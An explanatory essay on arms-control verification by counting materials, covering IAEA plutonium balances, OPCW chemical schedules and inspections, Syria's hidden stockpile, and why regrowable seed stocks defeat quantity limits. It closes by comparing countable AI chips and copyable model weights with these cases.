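# Self-replicating seed stocks, consumable precursors and copyable model weights in verification

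## What verification by counting requires

In verification by counting, inspectors check an arms agreement by tracking a material that the forbidden weapon needs. They calculate how much of it a state should hold and compare that with how much they find. An unexplained gap may mean that someone has diverted material to build weapons.

Verification by counting suits some weapons far better than others. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 26 March 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 29 April 1997, each ban a whole class of weapon, require members to get rid of existing stocks, and forbid them to acquire more. But only the CWC has inspectors who check declared quantities.

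Those inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies on what AI agreements could learn from older ones, reports that the OPCW oversees 193 member states. Members declare the plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors visit the plants to check the declarations. The three lists in the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* cover finished warfare agents and their precursors, which are chemicals that manufacturers use up in making other chemicals.

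The biological treaty has no such body. Wasil and colleagues describe it as relying on members' own commitments and voluntary exchanges of information, with no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of the treaty, and defectors revealed the programme.

The difference is partly political. The United States rejected one proposed verification scheme for the BWC because it feared for companies' proprietary information. The weapons themselves also differ. In *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, written while BWC members were negotiating an inspection protocol, Tucker noted that the volume of precursors is directly proportional to the amount of chemical agent produced. A biological producer, by contrast, can start from a small seed stock, a preserved culture from which the organism regrows in any amount. Tucker concluded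 that limits on the quantity of biological agents, for a country or a single site, were not technically feasible. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on checking quantities, but he still recommended compulsory declarations, short-notice visits and a permanent agency.

### The material balance

The OPCW took the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as its model, and material accounting is most fully worked out in nuclear inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, members without nuclear weapons accept IAEA "safeguards", which are inspections and measurements to detect the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use to bombs.

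The accounts had a commercial origin as well as a diplomatic one. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the first IAEA inspection of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley, New York, in 1969. Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium and uranium. The plant already had to give its customers a report on the material at the end of each run, because payment depended on it, and electricity companies usually sent their own agents to witness the important measurements. The IAEA's inspectors mostly stood by and wrote down the readings. Their later procedures grew out of this commercial arrangement.

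The core of the method is one equation, which IAEA (2022) sets out in its *Safeguards Glossary*. In words:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + receipts − removals) − closing inventory

The part in brackets is the stock expected from the records. "Receipts" covers everything that adds to the stock, including on-site production, and "removals" covers shipments, measured waste and known losses. The closing inventory is the amount measured at the end of the period. The equation applies to a defined area over a defined period, often a year, and the closing inventory of one period becomes the opening inventory of the next.

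Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in used fuel and ships out 7,900 kg. It should hold 600 kg. If the staff measure 560 kg, the material unaccounted for is 40 kg.

Whether 40 kg of plutonium is alarming depends on two more numbers. One is the significant quantity, the smallest amount whose diversion an agreement must be able to detect. For nuclear material, the IAEA defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The current values are 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so by this measure 40 kg of plutonium is enough for five bombs. These figures allow for unavoidable losses in manufacture, and the IAEA cautions in its glossary against confusing them with critical masses.

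The other number is the measurement error, which is practically nil for some materials. The IAEA distinguishes material in item form, such as fuel assemblies that an inspector can identify individually, from material in bulk form, such as liquids and powders. If all the material is in item form, the material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem that needs investigating. In a bulk plant, a non-zero result is normal because nobody can weigh and sample tonnes of solution exactly.

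The expected measurement uncertainties in the glossary's table range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a store of waste. These are standard deviations, so about two results in three should fall within that distance of the truth. The values date from the 1970s but don't seem badly out of date. The IAEA's 2019 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* still gives uncertainties of 1–2% of the measured value once sampling is included.

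### Why a small percentage is a large problem

A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with 1% uncertainty has an uncertainty of 80 kg on its annual balance, ten times the significant quantity. The 40 kg in the example is half a standard deviation, and the plant would show a shortfall at least that big in about three years out of ten even if nobody had taken any plutonium.

The throughput is realistic. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, puts 8 kg at about 0.1% of the annual plutonium throughput of Japan's Rokkasho plant, which is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year.

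The real threshold for detection is worse than 80 kg. An inspectorate wants few false alarms, say 5%, and a good chance of catching a real diversion, say 95%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 5% limit on false alarms means raising the alarm only when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, here about 132 kg. For a true loss to push the result past that line 95% of the time, it has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The detectable loss is therefore:

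3.29 × relative uncertainty × throughput = 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

This amount is about 33 significant quantities. Lyman reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the same formula in 1990 and got 246 kg for Rokkasho, so he must have used a slightly lower throughput. If a thief takes only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5% to about 6%.

Balancing the accounts more often helps only to a limited extent. With monthly balances, and generously assuming that the 1% still held for each, the smallest detectable loss in any one month would be about 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and a thief could take a smaller amount every month.

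Real plants have had gaps of roughly this size. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the IAEA's performance, collected several examples.

At a Japanese plant making plutonium fuel, the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator said powder had stuck to the insides of the equipment. Its instrument for measuring the powder in place had an overall uncertainty of about 15%, or some 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. The operator eventually took the equipment apart and cleaned it, which cost $100 million including replacements, and found that most of the missing plutonium was still in the plant. In November 1996, more than two years after the discrepancy became public, it announced that the gap was below 10 kg.

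At the Thorp plant in Britain, a pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities, for some nine months before anyone confirmed the leak. The plant's safeguards department noticed the first sign in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, when less material was arriving at the measuring tank than the fuel should have contained. Material accounting therefore revealed the loss before any safety indicator did. The delay is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic, which implies that large losses are detected late and small ones may not be detected at all.

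### What seals and cameras add

Late detection matters because a bomb-maker may need little time. The IAEA estimates that turning pure plutonium oxide into metal weapon components takes one to three weeks if the facilities are ready. Even an accurate annual balance could reveal a diversion months after the components were made.

At large plants, the IAEA supplements the figures with other evidence. Its guidance for plant designers describes cameras and radiation sensors that detect movement, walls and tanks that limit the routes out, and seals that show whether anyone has tampered with the openings. Once inspectors have measured a container, an unbroken seal lets them rely on that measurement instead of repeating it. Inspectors call this "continuity of knowledge".

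Seals and cameras help because their errors, unlike weighing error, don't grow with throughput. Weighing error can hide a larger theft in a larger plant, but a seal is either intact or broken whether there are ten kilograms behind it or ten tonnes. Someone who hides a theft within the measurement error still has to carry the plutonium out past the cameras at the doors.

Operating records can serve the same purpose. Ehinger and Johnson describe a small German plant in Karlsruhe where inspectors followed the paper charts that recorded events in 25 tanks. The data came from the operator and nobody had authenticated them, but hiding a diversion would have required falsifying many charts by hand so that they all agreed.

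A measurement yields a quantity with a known uncertainty, whereas monitoring, according to the IAEA guide, gives a qualitative result. If a camera fails for a night, inspectors cannot express the resulting doubt in kilograms. Both methods cover only the places that inspectors know about.

### Five conditions

This section draws its five conditions for making a material countable from nuclear and chemical practice, and from Tucker's account of why the biological case is different. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW publishes such a list.

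1. The material does not multiply. If it can grow between one inventory and the next, the books predict nothing. Plutonium bends this rule, since reactors create it out of uranium. But they create it at a rate that follows from the power they generate, and the IAEA has a bookkeeping entry, "nuclear production", for exactly this. What the condition really excludes is growth that leaves no record, such as that of a microbe in a flask.

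2. Input and output stand in a known ratio. An inspector who knows how much went in can then say how much should have come out. Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai shows what happens when the ratio is uncertain. In January 2003, Lyman writes, Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than the incoming fuel should have held, by calculation. It later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, and was left with 59 kg that it could not place.

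3. The material enters through few points. The IAEA divides each plant into areas where it can measure every transfer in or out, and this would be impossible if plutonium could turn up from anywhere. Chemical precursors come from factories or across borders. Disease organisms, as Tucker points out, are also available from sick animals.

4. The significant quantity is large compared with the counting error. The Karlsruhe plant produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year, so the formula above gives a detectable loss of about 10 kg, close to the 8 kg that matters. Rokkasho misses by a factor of more than thirty with the same material and the same percentage. For chemical weapons the margin is much wider, because Tucker puts a militarily significant stock at 80 to 1,000 tonnes, against kilograms or tens of kilograms for biological agents.

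5. The opening inventory is reliable. Every later balance starts from it, so a stock that a state hid before the first inspection never shows up as a discrepancy. This is no hypothetical worry. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) recalls that in 1992 inspectors in North Korea found the government concealing how much nuclear material it had produced earlier. In Iraq, after the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that a covert weapons programme had been running partly in the neighbourhood of sites under safeguards. The books for the declared material could have been perfect in both countries.

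The fifth condition changed nuclear inspection the most. Until the 1990s, the IAEA had concentrated on checking that declarations were correct rather than complete. More accurate weighing could not show whether a declaration had left anything out. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check both correctness and completeness, which led in 1997 to a model agreement giving inspectors wider rights to information and access.

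Verification by counting can be useful without meeting every condition on the list. Nuclear safeguards fail the fourth condition at the largest plants, but states still rely on them, with seals and cameras to make up the shortfall. Some failures are more serious than others, though. When measurement is poor, more instruments or more frequent visits can reduce the uncertainty. But if a trace of the material can become any amount of it, the significant quantity shrinks towards zero, and even a perfectly accurate material balance would not be enough for verification.

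### Chips, weights and the two comparisons

People who design agreements on artificial intelligence have started to look to these older regimes. Wasil and colleagues list verification as the first lesson from their cases, and they contrast the inspection powers of the IAEA and the OPCW with the weakness of the biological treaty. There are two obvious candidates for what an AI inspector would count, and they behave very differently.

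An AI accelerator is a specialised chip that does the calculations for training and running AI models, mostly by doing enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Developers of the largest models use many thousands of these chips together, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town.

The other is the trained model, which consists largely of a long list of learned numbers, called weights, stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who has the files can copy them exactly, and the copy works as well as the original.

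Training produces the weights, which are numbers that start out more or less random. The chips run the model on a batch of data, calculate how far its output is from the desired one, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this with the next batch. For a large model, this takes weeks or months. During inference, the chips use the finished model to calculate an answer to each request, and the weights don't change. Running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training did, though a company serving millions of users may run many copies.

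Accelerator chips, like chemical precursors, are physical goods that are made in factories and traded, and a large project needs a lot of them. Chips are easier to count than any chemical because they are items in the IAEA's sense. An inspector can count them one by one, which avoids the 1% error that causes so much trouble at Rokkasho. But chips do not fully meet the second condition. Making nerve agent uses up the precursor in a fixed proportion, whereas a chip can be used again after a training run, so an agreement may have to count the computation as well as the chips.

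The second comparison is between model weights and seed stocks. Both are small relative to what their holder can produce with them, and both can be stolen without the original holder losing anything that an inventory would reveal. The likeness may be only partial, but to the extent that it holds, counting copies of a model is as hopeless as counting bacteria. One difference is that bacteria need little more than warmth and broth to multiply, whereas weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips, which an inspector might be able to count.

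## Chemical precursors: how production and trade are counted

Inspectors can keep accounts of a precursor because chemical reactions combine molecules in fixed proportions. If each molecule of a warfare agent needs one molecule of the precursor, a factory cannot make more molecules of the agent than it had of the precursor.

To get from molecules to tonnes, chemists use the molar mass, which is the mass in grams of a fixed, very large number of molecules. For a reaction that turns one molecule of precursor into one molecule of product:

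largest possible output = input × (molar mass of product ÷ molar mass of precursor)

Suppose each molecule of an imaginary precursor, with a molar mass of 120 g/mol, makes one molecule of an imaginary agent, with a molar mass of 150 g/mol. A factory with 100 tonnes of the precursor can then make at most 125 tonnes of the agent, which is heavier because other ingredients add to it. Better equipment cannot raise this limit. Real factories make less because some of the precursor is left unreacted or ends up in by-products. At a yield of 80%, the factory would make 100 tonnes of the agent.

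The ceiling alone is rarely enough to show misuse, because many precursors have lawful uses. It is more practical to check whether the lawful product accounts for all the precursor. Suppose the factory reports turning its 100 tonnes into a pesticide with a molar mass of 160. The maximum output would be 133 tonnes, so at the factory's normal yield of 90%, it should have made 120 tonnes. But its sales and stocks total only 108 tonnes, which would have required 90 tonnes of precursor. The other 10 tonnes could have become at most 12.5 tonnes of agent.

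If the normal yield varies between 88% and 92% from year to year, the estimate of missing precursor ranges from 8 to 12 tonnes. An error of this size would make a plutonium account useless, but it is tolerable here. To make 80 tonnes of agent, the bottom of Tucker's range for a militarily significant stock, a state would need at least 64 tonnes of the hypothetical precursor, more than five times the largest estimate of what is missing. But someone planning a single attack would need far less, and an account kept in tonnes wouldn't show the loss.

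Inspectors can also check records against physical evidence. Tucker notes that a state has to stockpile chemical agents in multi-ton quantities or produce them in large volume before use, and that full-scale production takes a fairly large industrial site. Nerve agents leave durable traces, so a factory that made them is difficult to clean thoroughly.

### Three schedules and their thresholds

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and a few of their immediate precursors, which have hardly any peaceful use beyond small amounts for medicine and research. Schedule 2 contains chemicals, many of them precursors, that industry makes in modest quantities. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes on a large scale, including some that armies used as weapons in the First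 World War.

The convention's Verification Annex sets the rules for each schedule:

- For Schedule 1, a country may hold no more than one tonne in total for permitted purposes. Both governments must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before a transfer.
- For Schedule 2, governments must declare sites that make, process or consume more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical. Routine inspection begins at ten times those amounts.
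- For Schedule 3, governments must declare sites that make more than 30 tonnes a year. Routine inspection begins at 200 tonnes.

Governments also have to list factories that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, with a lower threshold for some types. The convention covers these factories, even if they have never handled a scheduled chemical, because their equipment might be able to make one.

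On-site checks depend on the schedule. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors have up to 96 hours to check that the amounts made, processed and consumed match the declaration, that nobody has diverted the chemical, and that the site isn't making any Schedule 1 chemicals. They compare purchases, production logs, stocks and sales, much as in the pesticide example. At Schedule 3 sites and the other factories, a routine inspection normally lasts no more than 24 hours, and inspectors see the records only if the host government agrees that it would help. Inspectors there mainly look for chemicals or equipment that don't fit the declaration.

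Only Schedule 2 sites get something close to a full material balance. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 229 of these sites among 5,072 facilities open to inspection.

### How often inspectors come

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. The last column of this table divides the number of facilities open to inspection by the number of inspections that year.

| Type of facility | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Years to reach all at this rate |
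|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other chemical factories | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 |

These intervals are averages, and some sites are inspected more often than others, but visits are rare for most of the industry. At the 2024 rate, a Schedule 3 site has about a one-in-four chance of being inspected in a decade. Tucker estimated that converting a pesticide factory to make nerve agent would take several weeks, so a state would have ample time to do this between visits.

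The number of inspections has also fallen. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019 and about 80 in 2020 and 2021, and the number had recovered only to 200 by 2024. Inspectors took samples at six sites that year, compared with 11 in 2015. The corresponding report on 2025 went before members at their annual conference in late November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

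The 200 inspections produced no formal "uncertainties", but 11 left issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the declaration include more information. Three inspections were of factories that were on the inspection list only because of a mistake in the declaration. Of the 102 members that submitted annual declarations of past activities, 76 did so on time.

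Routine visits cover only declared sites, but the convention also lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site, declared or not. Tucker, who wanted the same combination of routine visits and challenge inspections for biological weapons, argued that it puts a cheat in a dilemma, because declaring a factory exposes it to routine visits and hiding it risks being caught. The argument depends on governments being willing to request challenge inspections, and none did in 2024.

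### Why most trade records do not match

The OPCW's second set of figures covers trade. Each government reports every year how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported from and exported to each other country. Every export is another country's import, so the two governments' reports should agree, and the OPCW can compare them without an inspection.

The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes two ways in which the exporter's and importer's declarations can disagree. In one, the exporter reports an amount above the declaration threshold and the importer reports nothing. In the other, both report the trade but their figures differ by more than the threshold. The threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals is 30 tonnes, so if one country reports exporting 50 tonnes and the other reports importing 25, the OPCW does not treat the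 25-tonne gap as a discrepancy. If the importer reports 15 tonnes, the OPCW does treat the 35-tonne gap as one.

Even with this tolerance, most of the records do not match. The declarations for 2023 showed 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members. Of the 807 transfers above the threshold, 567 (70%) had discrepancies, involving 89 states. For 2019, the Stimson Center gives 581 discrepancies in 817 transfers (71%), involving 92 states. The rate barely changed in four years, so whatever causes the mismatches has persisted.

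The OPCW's annual report does not break the discrepancies down by cause and records only that its staff follow them up with the governments. Honest bookkeeping could produce them. If a ship leaves port with 100 tonnes in December and arrives in January, the exporter counts the cargo in one year and the importer in the next, so both years show a mismatch even though the whole cargo arrived.

Transit countries can have a similar effect, and a single shipment can produce two discrepancies. Suppose a cargo goes from country A to country B through a port in country C. A may report an export to C, which reports no import because the goods were only passing through. B may report an import from A, which reported no export to B. Governments may also differ over whether to count a chemical in a diluted mixture, and a trading company may not realise that a branded product contains a scheduled chemical.

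A mismatch is therefore poor evidence of diversion. It is a difference between two governments' annual totals, not between measured quantities as in a nuclear material balance. Mismatches also involve 89 states, nearly half the membership, and it is implausible that all of them are running secret weapons programmes.

A mismatch gives the OPCW little evidence of diversion. As a rough illustration, assume that one transfer in 1,000 conceals a diversion and that every diversion causes a mismatch. Because around 70% of honest transfers also cause one, finding a mismatch raises the chance of a diversion only from 0.1% to about 0.14%. A diversion could easily go unnoticed among more than 500 clerical mismatches.

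Schedule 1 shows that the problem can be solved, at least on a small scale. Members declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023, and both the sender and the receiver had notified and declared 28 of them. If about one honest transfer in 29 fails to match, then by the same calculation a mismatch raises the probability of diversion from 0.1% to nearly 3%. That would justify a serious inquiry, although a single mismatch is little evidence from which to estimate the rate. Schedule 1 records probably match more often because both governments have to report each shipment before it moves, whereas for the other schedules they add up a year's trade afterwards.

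Members also traded a much smaller volume of Schedule 2 chemicals than Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023, about 9,300 tonnes compared with about 569,000. The 64 tonnes needed in the imaginary example would be 0.7% of the Schedule 2 total but 0.01% of the Schedule 3 total. No account of world trade will balance to within 0.01%. The fixed proportion is useful for a single factory or shipment, where 64 tonnes is a large share of the total.

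### Substitutes and home-made precursors

The ceiling on output applies only to agent made from the precursor that inspectors count. If a state can make the agent another way, or make a different agent that does the same job, it can build weapons from something else while the account still balances. Counting therefore limits the total only if every workable route to the weapon uses a material on the list. The same is true of verification by counting any other material.

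Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any chemical intended for use as a chemical weapon counts as one, whether or not it is listed in a schedule, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). But governments report their trade figures by schedule, so those figures don't cover every chemical that the prohibition does.

Chlorine, the plainest example, is an ordinary industrial chemical that armies used as a weapon in the First World War. It is on none of the schedules, so routine trade reports cannot reveal a stock held for use as a weapon. In 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council demanded that Syria declare any such chlorine, along with its sarin and sarin precursors.

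New agents cause the same difficulty. Tucker thought relatively few chemicals were suitable for military use, but he allowed that states might develop new ones. Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules in 2018. That year, Russia used one in Britain and a woman died, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. OPCW members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 the following year. The British government also considers it highly likely that Russia used epibatidine, a toxin outside the schedules, to poison the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. These were poisonings of individuals, so the quantities would have been far too small for material accounting even if the agents had been scheduled. But they show that the schedules are updated after new weapons appear, sometimes years later.

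The convention partly addresses substitution by making 4,441 other chemical factories subject to inspection. Inspectors check what a factory can make instead of tracking a particular chemical. This still works if a producer changes ingredients, but it does without the numerical ceiling, and inspectors visit about 3% of these factories each year.

A state can also keep a precursor out of the trade records by making it domestically. Tucker writes that precursors "must be imported or synthesized", and only imports have a foreign exporter who files a matching report. For domestic production, the OPCW depends on the state's own declaration of its factories and on inspections of them. The OPCW could instead track the precursor's ingredients, and then the ingredients of those, but the chemicals tend to become more common with each step back. Although the fixed proportions hold at every step, the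 amount a weapons programme needs becomes a smaller and smaller share of what the country's industry already uses.

### Syria's opening declaration

All of these accounts start from what a state declares. Syria joined the convention in September 2013 to avert airstrikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). It declared a stockpile, 26 locations and, eventually, 27 production facilities.

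Judged by its own declaration, Syria met all its obligations. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have been destroyed, and inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 facilities. In the balance equation, the opening inventory minus removals was zero, which matched the closing inventory.

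But the opening inventory was false. From 2014, a team of OPCW specialists compared the declaration with other evidence and raised 26 issues. Under questioning, Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on six previously undeclared warfare agents, and a substantial quantity of munitions. By the end of 2024, the OPCW regarded seven of the 26 issues as resolved. The other 19 involved what it called "large quantities of potentially undeclared or unverified chemical agents and chemical munitions".

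In one case, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a government research centre in Barzah in November 2018. They were still asking about it when they visited in November 2024, and they received no new technical information. A sample can show that a chemical was present, but working out how much there was and where it went requires records or witnesses, both of which the government controlled.

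That changed on 8 December 2024, when President Bashar al-Assad fled the country. OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025 with the new authorities' support. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme. By late May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained one warfare agent in August 2025, and further samples from January 2026 contained another.

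In January 2026, the Syrian authorities handed over 34 boxes of documents, which the OPCW (2026) put at more than 50,000 pages. Syria's emergency minister, Raed al-Saleh, told the annual conference that the total had passed 100,000 pages by that November, according to SANA's *الصالح*.

The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors discovered dozens of chemical munitions at several undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands more pages of documents. Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) gives the count from Syria's mission to the OPCW as 54 bombs like those the old government dropped on al-Lataminah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those it fired at Eastern Ghouta in 2013. The mission also mentioned ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing it. If the mission's comparison with 2013 is right, weapons of the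 type that led to Syria's accession were still in the country more than 12 years later.

Syria then declared 42 of the bombs and destroyed them in August, and the OPCW verified their destruction. In *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, a report for the Syrian state news agency, Ibrahim (2026) quotes the OPCW's head as calling this the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. Ibrahim does not mention the other 12 bombs or the surface-to-surface munitions. In early November, an OPCW team identified what it believes is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

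OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, before all the issues with its chemical weapons declaration were resolved, as Euronews reported in *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Less than two months earlier, the OPCW had written that the declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete, with 19 issues outstanding. The decision seems to have rested on Syria's change of government and the new government's cooperation.

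Material accounting did little to expose Syria's hidden stock. Specialists found inconsistencies by asking questions, taking samples and reading documents, but for ten years the government could refuse to explain them. Inspectors reached the bombs only after that government fell. Even a cooperative government can lose track of items. After the new authorities told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, the cylinders disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

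Syria's hidden stock was finite, whatever its size, and the 42 bombs have permanently reduced it. Anyone replacing the bombs' contents would have to buy or make new precursor in a fixed proportion to the amount of agent.

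## Seed stocks: why counting fails for organisms that regrow

Syria permanently lost the contents of the 42 bombs it destroyed, but a state that destroys most of a bacterial culture loses very little, because it can regrow the culture from what remains. Laboratories depend on this when they keep a seed stock, usually frozen or freeze-dried, and grow a new batch from a little of it whenever they need one.

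While food and space last, a population of single-celled organisms doubles at regular intervals:

N = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

N₀ is the starting amount, N is the amount after time t, and d is the doubling time. Warm, well-fed baker's yeast doubles roughly every two hours. One milligram, a barely visible speck, becomes about a gram after ten doublings, or 20 hours, and just over a kilogram after 20 doublings, or 40 hours.

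Ten more doublings would make a tonne, but only with enough sugar and air and a big enough tank. A kilogram of yeast, by dry weight, takes about two kilograms of sugar, so an inspector could roughly estimate a factory's output from its sugar purchases, but not from the amount of seed.

Turning the formula round gives the time needed to reach a given amount:

t = d × log₂(N ÷ N₀)

Suppose inspectors find the milligram of yeast and destroy 99.9% of it. The remaining microgram needs ten more doublings than the milligram would have needed to reach a kilogram, which delays the owner by 20 hours. If the inspectors had destroyed 99.9% of a chemical precursor, the owner's maximum output would have fallen by 99.9%.

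### The argument against a ceiling

If a treaty allowed each laboratory up to 100 grams of yeast, a laboratory with one milligram would have a hundred-thousandth of the limit but could exceed it in about 33 hours. An inspector could find no breach at nine on Monday morning, and the laboratory could be over the limit by Tuesday evening.

For a dangerous organism, the argument against such a limit runs like this:

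1. A treaty has to permit small amounts, because people who develop vaccines, diagnose disease and prepare defences against attack need them.
2. A small amount can become a militarily useful one within days or weeks.
3. A small amount is easy to hide.
4. So a ceiling on quantity gives neither warning nor assurance. A state below the ceiling may be days away from exceeding it, and a state that declares nothing may have a vial in a freezer.

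The BWC bans holding a biological agent unless both the type and the amount suit a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, but it sets no numerical limits. Tucker notes that vaccine makers may grow pathogens in bulk, so even a large tank of dangerous bacteria does not prove a breach.

He also estimates that a state could produce a militarily significant quantity, only kilograms or tens of kilograms, on demand in a few days or weeks. *Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation*, a chapter of a 1993 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, estimates that this would take days in a small, easily concealed facility. Negotiators working on a BWC inspection protocol in the 1990s raised the same difficulty about thresholds, which a laboratory could exceed within hours.

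A kilogram of bacteria is not yet a weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment describes reliable delivery to a target as technically difficult. Nearly 30 years later, Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, still thought that a viable weapon capable of mass casualties probably required specialist knowledge, time and resources. These difficulties suggest that fewer states or groups could succeed, but they don't make a limit on quantity effective, because it applies to growth, which is one of the easier steps. If the hard part is turning a culture into a weapon, inspectors should look for signs of that work, such as field tests and troop exercises, which satellites might detect.

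Quantity can still be a clue. If a vaccine plant grows ten times as much of a pathogen as its vaccine requires, inspectors have reason to ask for an explanation. But to judge whether the amount fits the stated purpose, they also need to know about doses, orders and waste. Finding only a small amount would not clear a plant of suspicion.

### Toxins, wild organisms and published sequences

Toxins are a useful test of the argument because these poisons come from living things but cannot reproduce. If a laboratory starts the year with 500 mg of a toxin, buys 200 mg and uses 300 mg, it should have 400 mg left. An unexplained shortfall is a real loss, as it would be with plutonium.

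American law reflects this difference. The US government keeps a list of the "select agents and toxins" it considers most dangerous, and laboratories that hold them must register and submit to security checks. For each toxin, the rules exempt researchers who hold no more than a set amount, such as 1 mg of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 mg of ricin. The rules set no exempt amount for listed bacteria or viruses. International law also limits some toxins by quantity. Ricin and saxitoxin are on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the national limit of one tonne applies to them.

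Accounting for a toxin has a weakness, though, because the organism that made it can make more. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that genetic engineers could transfer the genes for some toxins into bacteria, which could then produce kilograms of once-rare substances. A material balance can therefore show whether a laboratory has lost any of its existing stock, but not how much toxin a state could produce. It is most useful where there are few permitted holders and they hold small amounts.

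Nobody can draw up a complete opening inventory of an organism that also lives in the wild, because even a list of every vial in every laboratory in the country would leave out the natural sources. Tucker mentions sick animals and castor beans, which contain ricin. Wild organisms also make samples harder to interpret. Anthrax bacteria occur naturally in low concentrations in some environments, so inspectors who detect them near a suspected site may need control samples from elsewhere to show that they did not come from the local soil.

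For some viruses, a state may not need a physical sample. In 2002, researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Revill and colleagues observe that companies can now turn digital data into DNA, which is a problem for export controls designed to stop physical goods at a border. Like a model's weights, a sequence is a file that its holder can send abroad while keeping a copy.

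Making a virus this way takes skill and equipment, and someone usually has to order the DNA, which gives governments a place to intervene. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism, according to a *Science* headline in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. To be useful, a check on orders has to cover what the DNA encodes, since the amount ordered hardly matters.

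Stored cultures lose viability, meaning that some or all of their cells die, but a few survivors can be enough to regrow the stock. If 99.9% of the cells in a yeast culture die, regrowth takes ten extra doublings, the same 20 hours as before. Viruses multiply in bursts inside living cells, so the doubling formula describes them only roughly, but a few survivors can be enough for them too. A stock is eliminated only when nothing in it survives, which can be difficult to confirm. In 2015, the US Defense Department found that an army laboratory in Utah had for years been sending out anthrax samples that it wrongly believed it had killed.

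### What laboratory inventories have missed

Counting organisms failed even at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which had guards, trained staff and a database of its samples. In early 2009, the laboratory suspended most of its work on select agents after staff found vials that were not in the database. They then spent about four months going through the freezers. That June, the *Washington Post* reported that they had found more than 9,200 unlisted vials in a collection of about 70,000, or roughly 13%. Many dated from the work of scientists who had since left.

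The laboratory had more vials than its database listed, and nothing about the surplus suggested theft. But the laboratory could not have ruled theft out, because the database would have shown no gap if someone had taken one of the 9,200 unlisted vials. Even a correct database would have had a more basic flaw, because a vial that has lost a trace of its contents still counts as one vial.

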